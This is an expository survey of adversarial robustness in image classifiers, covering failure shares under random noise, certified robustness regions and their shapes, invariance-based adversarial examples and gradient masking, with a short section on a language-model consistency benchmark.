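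Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved the boundary can be before the argument fails. They measured how far one has to go in a random direction before the label changes. For a flat boundary, this distance is on the order of √d times the radius, where √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10. They proved a similar relation for boundaries whose curvature is small enough.

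Fawzi and colleagues measured how sharply the boundary bends at a point by finding, on each side, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on that side. They used the smaller of the two balls. Their theorem for random lines requires every such ball to have a radius of at least 5d times the distance from the input to the boundary, where d is the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates and a distance of 0.5, the radius must be at least 7,680. Valid CIFAR-10 pictures form a cube with a diagonal of only 55, so the boundary would have to be almost perfectly flat across the entire cube. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they found that their estimates were very accurate for the deep networks they tested.

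An adversary with partial control can choose the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The distance needed to cause an error then falls to about √(d/m) times the radius. With control over just 1% of the dimensions, it is about ten times the radius, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still cause an error at a much shorter distance than pure noise.

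Ford and colleagues tested the linear formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD found. Most of the results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed from it the most, and its errors were further away than predicted. Some of that difference may be because PGD missed closer errors.

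The formula can roughly estimate the distance to one kind of error but miss a much closer error of another kind, as happened with an ImageNet picture of a panda. At s = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, but an attack that could aim for any class found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the picture as an indri.

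A related result holds for boundaries of any shape, but it concerns the distance from the *noisy* copies. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a network misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −sΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a 1% error rate at s = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape puts errors further from the typical noisy copy at the same error rate. Ford and colleagues measured these distances for five networks and found them already close to the limit, so a network would have to make fewer mistakes in noise to move errors much further from noisy images.

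### A bound for deep ReLU networks

A network's structure can limit its failure share even when the boundary is not flat. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proved such a limit for fully connected ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. These networks' units divide the input space into convex pieces with flat faces. The label is constant within each piece, and no piece has more faces than the network has units, however the units are arranged in layers.

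Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest face, N the number of units and ℓ the length of a perturbation in a random direction. The chance of crossing any one face is at most exp(−a²d/(2ℓ²)). Adding up the chances for all the faces gives

P(label changes) ≤ N · exp(−a²d/(2ℓ²))

For fixed a and ℓ, the bound shrinks exponentially as the dimension d increases and grows only in proportion to the number of units. Kůrková concludes that deep ReLU networks are well suited to high-dimensional data and that random testing is unlikely to find their adversarial examples.

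The benefit of high dimension depends on keeping the total length of the noise fixed. If the noise per pixel is fixed instead, ℓ is about s√d, and d cancels out, leaving a bound of N · exp(−a²/(2s²)). Like the linear formula, this doesn't depend on dimension. With a = 0.5 and s = 0.2, each face contributes 4.4%, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative once the network has 23 units.

The distance a to the nearest face can be much smaller than the radius, which is the distance to the nearest wrong answer, because a large network has many faces and crossing one often leaves the label unchanged. The theorem explains why failures can be rare in random directions, but it would give useful numbers for a large network only if the noise were very small. Its proof does not cover convolutional networks, which are the usual choice for images.

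### Estimating small failure shares

Because such bounds are loose, researchers usually measure the failure share by running the network on random perturbations. The simplest method is to draw many noisy copies of the input and count the errors. If N independent copies produce no errors, the failure share is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without an error.

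Estimating the share of a neighbourhood that fails with high precision takes many samples, even when failures are common. *Scalable Quantitative Verification* calculates that a standard confidence bound would require over 55 million samples to check whether the share is below 10%, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. At 70.9 milliseconds per run, the time for one optimised image network, this would take 1,083 hours on a graphics processor.

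The paper's tool, PROVERO, uses sequential testing to avoid most of this work. It first checks whether the share is far below or far above the threshold, because a wide gap takes few samples to detect. If neither check succeeds, it tests for narrower gaps, and it runs the full test only if the share is very close to the threshold. The tool divides the permitted risk of error among all the tests it might run, so stopping early does not weaken the guarantee. In the example above, if the true share were 30%, PROVERO would need only 4,246 samples to establish that the share is over 10%.

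For each image, the tool can also search for the largest distance at which it can certify a failure share below about one in a thousand. If every boundary were flat, this distance would be proportional to the L2 radius. It did correlate with the distances that attacks found, but how strongly depended on the network and the attack. For one convolutional MNIST network, the correlation was 0.96 with PGD and 0.75 with the Carlini-Wagner attack. For a DenseNet, a much deeper image network, the figures were 0.72 and 0.49. The failure share therefore helps identify which images are easy to attack, but it cannot replace running the attack.

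Very rare failures call for a different method. Multilevel splitting, which *A Statistical Approach* adapted to neural networks, breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations. Score each by the highest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so that a score of zero or more counts as a failure.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the perturbations reach, and discard the rest.
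3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.
5. Multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If six rounds each keep 10% and a seventh and final round keeps 40%, the estimated failure share is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million. A failure ten times rarer takes about one more round, whereas plain sampling would need ten times as many samples. If there are no failures, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. It then returns zero, which doesn't prove that there are no failures.

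The paper tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network and found that 172 of them could fail. Multilevel splitting found failures for all 172. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with ten billion samples per property. It took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for multilevel splitting.

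In another experiment, the researchers tracked failure shares on 50 handwritten digits while they trained a network to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.1. Failures at a distance of 0.2 became rarer, but those at 0.3 began to increase after about 20 passes through the data. The failure share can therefore fall at one distance while it rises at a larger one.

### Adversarial training or random noise

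A network can train on random perturbations or on the worst ones an attack can find. Random perturbations seem the natural choice if only random failures matter. PRBench compares the two approaches across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. The training methods it covers include standard training, six kinds of adversarial training, several kinds of training on random perturbations, and a hybrid.

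The results below are for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues calculate failure shares only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns are their results multiplied by the accuracy on unaltered images, so that initial mistakes count too.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Failure share at ±0.08 | Failure share at ±0.12 | Accuracy in noise at ±0.08 | Accuracy in noise at ±0.12 |
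|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 3.8% | 14.7% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

Adversarial training gives the lowest failure share in every comparison, including tests with Gaussian and Laplace noise. Zhang and colleagues propose, based on results like these, the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods to reduce random failures, because adversarial training already reduces them.

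That conclusion depends on the failure share excluding images that a network already gets wrong without noise. For the adversarially trained (PGD) network, that is 16% of the images. If we count those mistakes, the network trained on Gaussian noise is clearly more accurate at ±0.08 and equally accurate at ±0.12. When the test noise is also Gaussian, the PGD network is slightly ahead at a setting of 0.10, with 79% accuracy against 78%. So adversarial training preserves a larger share of the network's initially correct answers, but under mild or moderate noise it does not necessarily produce more correct answers overall.

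Training on noise gives almost no protection against an adversary. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the network trained on uniform noise classified 0.05% of test images correctly, compared with 49% for the adversarially trained network. Uniform noise of ±0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017 per coordinate, so by the linear formula, a flat boundary only 0.04 away in L2 gives a failure share of 1%. An adversary who changes every coordinate by 0.03 moves the image by 1.66, about 40 times as far. Training on noise can therefore make random failures rare while adding very little to the radius.

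An average failure share also doesn't show how failures are distributed across images. At ±0.03, the standard network's average was 2.4%, but the share was at most 1% for 90% of the images it classified correctly. The remaining 10% accounted for most of the failures.

Noise training was also faster than PGD training, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data compared with 30. Its failure shares differed less between training and test images, with a gap of 4.8 percentage points at ±0.03 compared with 11.4 for PGD training. The hybrid method, AT-PR, searches for adversarial examples surrounded by other wrong answers, on the principle that correcting a large patch of errors reduces the failure share more than correcting a small one. It reached an accuracy of 86.4% on unaltered images and a failure share of 1.9% at ±0.08, both slightly better than PGD training, but it took 160 seconds per pass.

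### Neighbourhoods of questions

Language models need a different kind of neighbourhood, because no standard norm measures how close two questions are in meaning. Adding a small random number to each pixel of a photograph leaves its subject unchanged, but a sentence has no equivalent operation. Changing "is" to "isn't" alters a few characters and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact.

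One can instead define a neighbourhood by listing its members, which are several versions of a question written to need the same skill and be equally difficult. The correct answer may differ between versions, so the test is whether the model gets each one right, rather than whether its answer stays the same. Such a neighbourhood has no radius, because there is no distance to measure, but it still has a failure share. Even a single question can have a failure share, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer differently on another try.

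*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a benchmark built on this principle. Its 544 prompts cover 20 basic skills and are arranged in groups of four, called families. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and in every family of variants they gave at least one right answer within four tries. Their scores for consistency, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, were lower, between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

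The single-try score corresponds to one minus an average failure share. The consistency score is closer to a worst-case measure, because one mistake can make a whole series of answers count as a failure. Some of the drop between them is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to automate a task that has to work every time.

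Four variants are also a very small sample of all the ways to ask a question. If a model answers all four correctly, its failure share for that family could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The benchmark measures a model's average consistency over many families more precisely than its reliability on any one of them.

The scores do not measure how often these models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that are hard for models. They built each family from a seed question that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text and symbols. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months and invites the public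 to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong.

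## Why regions are longer in some directions

A region is anisotropic if its extent depends on the direction. Suppose an input has two numbers, and its robustness region is an ellipse that reaches 0.5 to the left and right of the input and 4 above and below it. The robustness radius is the distance to the nearest edge, 0.5. The largest disc around the input inside the region has an area of 0.79, but the ellipse has an area of 6.28, eight times as much. An upward change of 3 is safe even though it is six times the radius.

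A ball understates the region's volume far more in high dimensions, because the ratios between the axis lengths multiply. If the region around a CIFAR-10 picture were an ellipsoid with half of its 3,072 axes twice as long as the others, its volume would be about 10⁴⁶² times that of the largest ball inside it.

### A few sensitive directions

Fawzi and colleagues found that boundaries near images are nearly flat in most directions and curved in a few. They studied two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 images, they located the nearest point on the boundary and measured how sharply the boundary bends there in each direction. Where it was curved, the boundary tended to wrap around the image, so that a sideways step from the nearest boundary point leads into the wrong class.

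To check whether different images share these directions, the researchers collected the most curved directions for 100 training images and reduced them to 200 common directions. The leading directions in this set also curved the boundary near validation images that were not used to choose them. LeNet made far more mistakes on images with noise added along the 200 directions than on images with equally large noise that had no component along them.

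For LeNet, the part of an adversarial perturbation along these directions was 64% as long as the whole perturbation. The figure was 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two images. Squared lengths add up across directions, and by that measure the shares are 41%, 6% and 1%. The network is therefore most sensitive along directions in which real images hardly differ. For ImageNet networks, a random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

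### Directions that the training data leave open

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers an explanation for this sensitivity. It assumes that each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, because realistic pictures of cats vary in far fewer ways than 3,072 pixel values can. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the input space minus the number of dimensions of the surface. Training examples determine the correct labels on the surface, but a classifier robust to changes of size ε has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around it. The tube extends in every dimension of the input space, including those in which the training data never vary.

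A linear classifier illustrates the problem. Let one class have x = 1 and the other x = −1, and let every example also have m further coordinates that are always zero. The classifier decides by the sign of x + c(z₁ + … + z_m), where the z's are the further coordinates. Every value of c fits the data perfectly, and training has no reason to change it, since it never affects the loss. But the distance from a data point to the boundary is

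1/√(1 + mc²)

With c = 0, the distance to the boundary is 1. It falls to 0.018 with c = 1 and m = 3,000 because the many unused directions together bring the boundary close, even though no single weight is large.

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) tested whether real networks are vulnerable along directions in which the data barely vary. They sorted the directions of CIFAR-10 by how much the pictures vary along them. The top 620 account for 99% of the variance, and the other 2,452 account for 1%. An attack restricted to those 2,452 directions succeeded much more often than random noise of the same size. It had to be about four times as large in L∞ size as an unrestricted attack to succeed about as often, but people could still easily recognise the altered pictures. The network could have ignored these directions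 with little loss of accuracy, but ordinary training had not made it do so. Because the unrestricted attack was stronger, high codimension explains only part of the network's fragility.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that adversarial training on balls around the data points needs an unrealistic number of points to cover the tube. They also proved that no single boundary is best in every norm, using two classes that lie on concentric spheres. In L2, the boundary that stays furthest from both classes is the sphere halfway between them. In L∞, the best boundary comes much closer to the inner sphere in places, because an L∞ ball is a cube, and its corners reach the outer sphere long before its faces do. With radii of 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the L2-optimal boundary is 1 away from the inner sphere everywhere, while the L∞-optimal one comes within about 0.05 of it in L2. This fits an earlier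 experiment they cite, in which a digit classifier trained against L∞ attacks fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks and to 0% under attacks that change only a few pixels.

### Guarantees with flat faces

Data that fill only a small part of the space also make robustness possible. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a classifier can be robust to changes of L2 size ε only if at least one class has most of its examples in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is because robustly classified examples must lie at least ε inside the decision region for their class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. Removing an outer layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99³⁰⁷², or about four parts in 10¹⁴, of its volume, so a class with most of its examples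 in what remains must be highly concentrated.

Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if each class is concentrated in its own small set and each set hardly overlaps the others even after they expand by 2ε. The proof gives no general way to find the classifier.

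For one kind of concentrated data, the researchers constructed a classifier. They assumed that each class lies near its own low-dimensional linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and that the training examples lie exactly on these subspaces. The certified regions are polyhedra, and selected training examples determine where their flat faces are. A nearby face limits the region only in that face's direction, whereas a ball would have to be smaller in every direction to stay behind the face. On MNIST, the polyhedron and the ball from randomized smoothing each covered some changes that the other did not, so the researchers combined the two.

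Pfrommer and colleagues used a simpler construction for photographs. Their classifier first projects the image onto the leading directions of variation in the data (450 for CIFAR-10), then applies randomized smoothing. Changes that the projection removes cannot affect the classification. The certified region is therefore a cylinder. It is round in the 450 directions the classifier keeps and extends along the other 2,622 as far as the limits on pixel values allow.

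The median certified volume was at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing, on a scale where the set of all possible pictures has volume 1. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, this difference of 1,202 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 per dimension. Accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. The certified radius in the directions that the classifier keeps was similar to that of ordinary smoothing, so protection against an adversary who uses those directions is about the same.

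### Certificates shaped as ellipsoids

Randomized smoothing certifies a ball if it adds equally strong noise to every pixel. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, showed that unequal noise certifies an ellipsoid. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in coordinate i, p_A the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change for any perturbation δ that satisfies

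√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) ≤ r, with r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Dividing each coordinate by its σᵢ makes the noise equally strong in every coordinate, so the usual guarantee holds within a ball of radius r in the rescaled space. Undoing the division turns the ball into an ellipsoid with half-axes σᵢr. For example, suppose there are two classes, the noise levels are 0.25 and 2, and 97.7% of noisy copies receive the right label. Then r = 2, and the half-axes are 0.5 and 4, as in the ellipse at the start of this section.

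The smallest σᵢ determines the size of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid, and hence the certified radius. Eiras and colleagues compare volumes using a "proxy radius", the geometric mean of the half-axes. For the ellipse, it is √(0.5 × 4), or 1.41. Their method, ANCER, adjusts the noise levels for each input to maximize the proxy radius, while aiming to keep the inner ball at least as large as the best ball that noise equal in all directions can certify.

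The table gives their averages for networks trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. Misclassified images count as zero.

| Noise level | CIFAR-10, radius | CIFAR-10, proxy radius | ImageNet, radius | ImageNet, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all images and pixels | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Chosen for each image | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Chosen for each image and pixel (ANCER) | 1.45 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 1.98 |

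The ellipsoids had more volume than the original balls, and the balls that fit inside the ellipsoids were also larger than the original ones. This is probably because better-placed noise raises the vote for the right label, which increases r and lengthens every axis. Certifying an image took longer with ellipsoids, at 2.7 seconds instead of 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 147 seconds instead of 110 on ImageNet.

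Choosing the noise separately for each input can invalidate the guarantee, which holds only if the classifier uses the same noise for the original picture and any altered copy. ANCER therefore keeps a memory of earlier inputs and checks new certificates against it. The classifier slows down as this memory grows, and its results can depend on the order in which pictures arrive. Pfrommer and colleagues object that it is then unclear which classifier the certificate covers.

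*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends the ellipsoid guarantee to other norms and noise distributions, and reports improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. In one version of the method, a small network chooses the noise from the unaltered picture, and the proof assumes that the classifier keeps this noise for altered copies. The proof is mathematically valid, but a deployed classifier that receives an attacked picture has no access to the unaltered one. Two other versions avoid this problem because they each use a fixed noise pattern for all inputs. The first pattern adds less noise at the centre, where the object usually is, than at the borders, and the second is learned from the training data.

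### Safe and unsafe directions

These certificates all show where a model's answer stays the same, but not where it should. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that addresses that question, Projected Displacement (PD), which concerns the true labels and does not depend on any model's answers.

A direction from an input is unsafe if moving far enough along it, without leaving the set of valid inputs, changes the true label. Otherwise it is safe. For an unsafe direction u, let g(x, u) be the distance from input x to the point where the true label changes. The score of a perturbation δ is

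PD(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance δ travels in direction u. Dividing by g turns it into a fraction of the distance to the true class boundary, so a score of 0.5 means the perturbation goes halfway. Without this normalisation, a short step towards a nearby class could look less dangerous than a longer step towards a remote one. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an exact score of 1 or less changes the true label.

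Nobody knows the true boundary for photographs, so the researchers estimate it from training data:

1. For each class, select 50 training images that represent its variety. A simple algorithm starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen.
2. For an input x, treat the direction towards each selected image of every other class as unsafe. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that gives 49,950 directions.
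3. Set g to half the distance to the selected image. The true label must change somewhere along the way, and halfway is a rough guess at where.

Suppose the only selected image from another class lies 4 units to the right of the input, so that g = 2. A change of 3 units to the right scores 1.5, while a change of 3 units upwards or to the left scores 0. Because g is half the distance, a score of at most 1 means that the altered image is at least as close in L2 to the original as to any selected image from another class. The changes that score at most 1 form a polyhedron with at most one face for each selected image.

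The main illustration is a photograph of a rose hip. The researchers altered it separately with Gaussian noise, motion blur and stronger colour saturation, and it still showed a rose hip each time. A fourth change turned it into a picture of another class. All four changes had an L∞ norm of 240/255, so this norm cannot distinguish them, but the fourth had a much higher PD score.

A photograph of a lionfish shows where the measure works and where it does not. The corruptions below were all at high severity, and none changed the label. The first row is a change to a picture of a different class.

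| Change | L∞ norm | PD score |
|---|---|---|
| Different class | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Saturation | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 |

PD handles noise, blur and compression well, but it rates fog, snow, and large changes in brightness or contrast as unsafe. This is probably because it still relies on L2 distances between pixels. Brightening a dark photograph moves it closer to every pale photograph in the training set, whatever they show. Average scores over 5,000 ImageNet pictures were similarly low for most corruptions and high for severe weather and digital changes.

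The researchers also tried a version that counts only the pixels of the main object. This version lowered the score for one background-only change from 1.4 to 0, but on the lionfish it raised the score for motion blur from 0.43 to 1.29. They caution that PD cannot rank two safe changes by how similar they look and is not designed to detect unfamiliar data.

PD can also limit which changes count as attacks on a model. Muthukumar and colleagues attacked six ImageNet models within an L∞ distance of 16/255, then scaled the changes back to meet a PD limit as well. Accuracy rose for all six, from 25% to 32% for the most robust model and from 4% to 17% for the least robust, which overtook another model. Part of the rise may come from the method, because the search for attacks did not use the PD limit. The researchers acknowledge that an attack designed for PD could result in lower accuracy.

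### Regions that are too wide

The rose hip example shows that a wider region isn't always better. A model that gives the same answer for every change up to an L∞ norm of 240/255 would correctly classify the noisy and blurred pictures but misclassify the one that now shows something else. The usual robustness tests would miss this mistake because they compare each answer with the original picture's label.

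An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that its true label changes but the model's answer does not. Such examples affect ordinary networks as well as robust ones. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that networks for a range of tasks ignored many task-relevant changes. They attributed this partly to the standard training loss, cross-entropy, and extended that loss to encourage networks to use all the relevant features. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that training for robustness within a ball made the problem worse than in undefended networks.

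Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* why a ball cannot avoid both kinds of mistake. Let ε* be the distance from a picture to the nearest one with a different true label. Simple norms do not match human perception, so other pictures with the original label can lie further away than ε*. A model whose answer is constant only up to ε* may be wrong about those pictures, but one whose answer is constant beyond ε* is wrong about the nearest picture with a different label. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise.

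A region of the right shape could include the noisy goldfinch and exclude the pineapple. But Tramèr and colleagues also proved that constructing a distance that always agrees with the true labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. An imperfect estimate such as PD can still improve on a norm.

They tested the argument on MNIST, the only image dataset for which models were robust at large distances. Their program took a digit, searched for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it within a fixed L∞ distance. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. At a distance of 0.4, the program succeeded for 37% of the digits and the manual edits for 88%.

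More robust models agreed with people less often. On the program's successful examples at a distance of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that distance never did. Only about 21 of the program's 100 attempts at this distance succeeded, so the percentages are imprecise, but the order was the same in the other tests. When the researchers trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, agreement with people fell steadily.

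A model can make these mistakes even when its robustness has been proven. One MNIST model was proven to keep the same answer on 87% of test images under any change within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On the program's 100 examples at that distance, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the manual edits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same even for changes that altered the correct answer.

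Models can learn regions this wide because MNIST's digits are centred and cleaned up, so the dataset lacks the in-between shapes that a person can draw by hand. Neither training nor ordinary test accuracy penalises a model for getting those shapes wrong. A model can also rely on features that predict the label only within the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST and remains one under large L∞ changes, but a shape with that many bright pixels isn't necessarily an 8.

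Rotating and shifting the digits during training made robust models agree with people more often, although those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network. Current photograph classifiers rarely have regions wide enough for the conflict to show, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that some defences for CIFAR-10 already aim to resist changes of up to 32/255 in L∞ distance. Other researchers have shown that changes this large can turn a CIFAR-10 picture of one class into a recognisable picture of another.

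## Confidence inside the region, and stable wrong answers

Two regions with the same radius can differ in how the network's confidence changes toward the edge. Past the edge, the network can be just as confident in a wrong answer. Neither steady confidence nor a flat loss measures how far away the edge is, although both look like signs of robustness.

### One radius, three loss curves

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. It is close to zero when p is near 1, and 0.69 when p is 0.5. Suppose there are two classes and the input is at distance 1 from a flat boundary. After a move of length t straight towards the boundary, let the correct class's score exceed the other by s(1 − t), where s controls how steeply the scores change. Softmax then gives

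p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(1 − t)))

The table shows the loss for three values of s.

| Distance moved t | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 5.01 | 25.00 |

The label changes at t = 1 in every column, so the radius is the same. With s = 50, the loss is flat for nine tenths of the way to that point and then rises sharply. Anyone who measured the loss only near the input would conclude that this network is the most robust of the three.

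### Relative sharpness

The table concerns flatness in the input. Walter and colleagues connected it to flatness in the weights by way of the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, φ, and the last layer multiplies the features by its weights, w, to produce the scores. A small change to the features therefore has the same effect on the scores as some small change to w. For a single input, their measure of how sharply the loss curves when w changes is

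κ = ‖w‖² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_k(1 − p_k)) × ‖φ‖²

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k classes. They call κ the relative sharpness, and a low value means a flat loss. The middle factor depends only on confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% sure.

Confidence can dominate the other two factors. Suppose one of two classes leads by 10 points, which makes the middle factor 0.00009. Multiplying w by 0.25 cuts the lead to 2.5 and raises the middle factor to 0.14. Although ‖w‖² is now 16 times smaller, κ is almost 100 times larger. Doubling w instead makes κ over 5,000 times smaller. Both changes multiply every score by the same factor, so the highest score stays highest and no label changes.

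### From sharpness to a safe distance

Walter and colleagues used κ to limit how much the loss can rise when the input moves by an L2 distance δ. Let L be the fastest rate at which the features can change with the input, a the shortest length the feature vector can have, and m the number of features. For a network at a minimum of the loss, their bound is

rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ / (2a²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24a³)

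Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen tolerance gives a distance within which the loss should not rise by more than that tolerance. This distance is larger for a flatter network, but only up to a limit, because the second term doesn't contain κ.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) identifies a gap in the proof. A full expansion of the loss also contains a term for its slope. Walter and colleagues drop this term because the slope is zero at a minimum, but training minimises the *average* loss, and the slopes of the losses on individual examples can cancel out without any of them being zero.

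Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0, so the model's best prediction is a probability of 2/3 for label 1. Moving one of the examples with label 1 to x = 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 200 times the 0.000011 that the published bound allows.

Opazo's corrected bound restores the slope. For a change of length d to the features,

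rise in loss ≤ d‖g‖ + B²d²/8

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the features and B is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the counterexample, with a tolerance of 0.0001, the safe distance falls from 0.030 to 0.00043. The missing term matters in trained networks too. Opazo tested five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 images each, moving the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. With a tolerance of 0.10, the distance calculated from curvature alone was too large for 24% of the network-image pairs.

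A valid bound on the loss can still certify a label. If the model's answer is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. The label therefore cannot change while the loss stays below 0.69. But low curvature isn't enough to establish such a bound, even close to the input. The corrected bound applies to changes in the features, so converting it into a distance between inputs requires a reliable value for L.

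### Rescaling a trained network

Walter and colleagues also tested the effect of sharpness directly, by multiplying the last layer's weights in trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. Their main example was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used a deliberately weak attack that moved each image by 0.001 in L2 at each of 25 steps, after which the original network still classified 90.3% of the images correctly. They then measured how the loss of each rescaled network changed along the same paths.

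In their example, the loss rose steadily from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose abruptly. The flat stretch varied in length between images and tended to be longer where κ was low at the original image. The pattern was the same for three other architectures and for CIFAR-100, although the link with κ was weaker there.

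We would expect these curves from the two-class example, in which the radius never changes. The radius also stays the same in a real network if rescaling multiplies every score by the same factor. However, many last layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each score. Walter and colleagues leave the bias out of their derivation and describe scaling only the weights, which can change labels if there is a bias. For example, if the weights contribute 2 and 1 to the scores of two classes and the biases are 0 and 1.5, the second class has the higher score, 2.5 to 2. Doubling only the weights gives the first class the higher score, 4 to 3.5. Scaling the biases by the same factor would prevent this.

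A further experiment shows that the flat stretch can be misleading. Under a standard PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, the original ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0%. After the researchers multiplied the last layer by 100, its accuracy under the same attack was 93%, as high as on unaltered images. Yet every adversarial example they had found for the original network also fooled the rescaled networks. The attack could no longer find such examples because it follows the slope of the loss, which had almost vanished. Researchers call this gradient masking.

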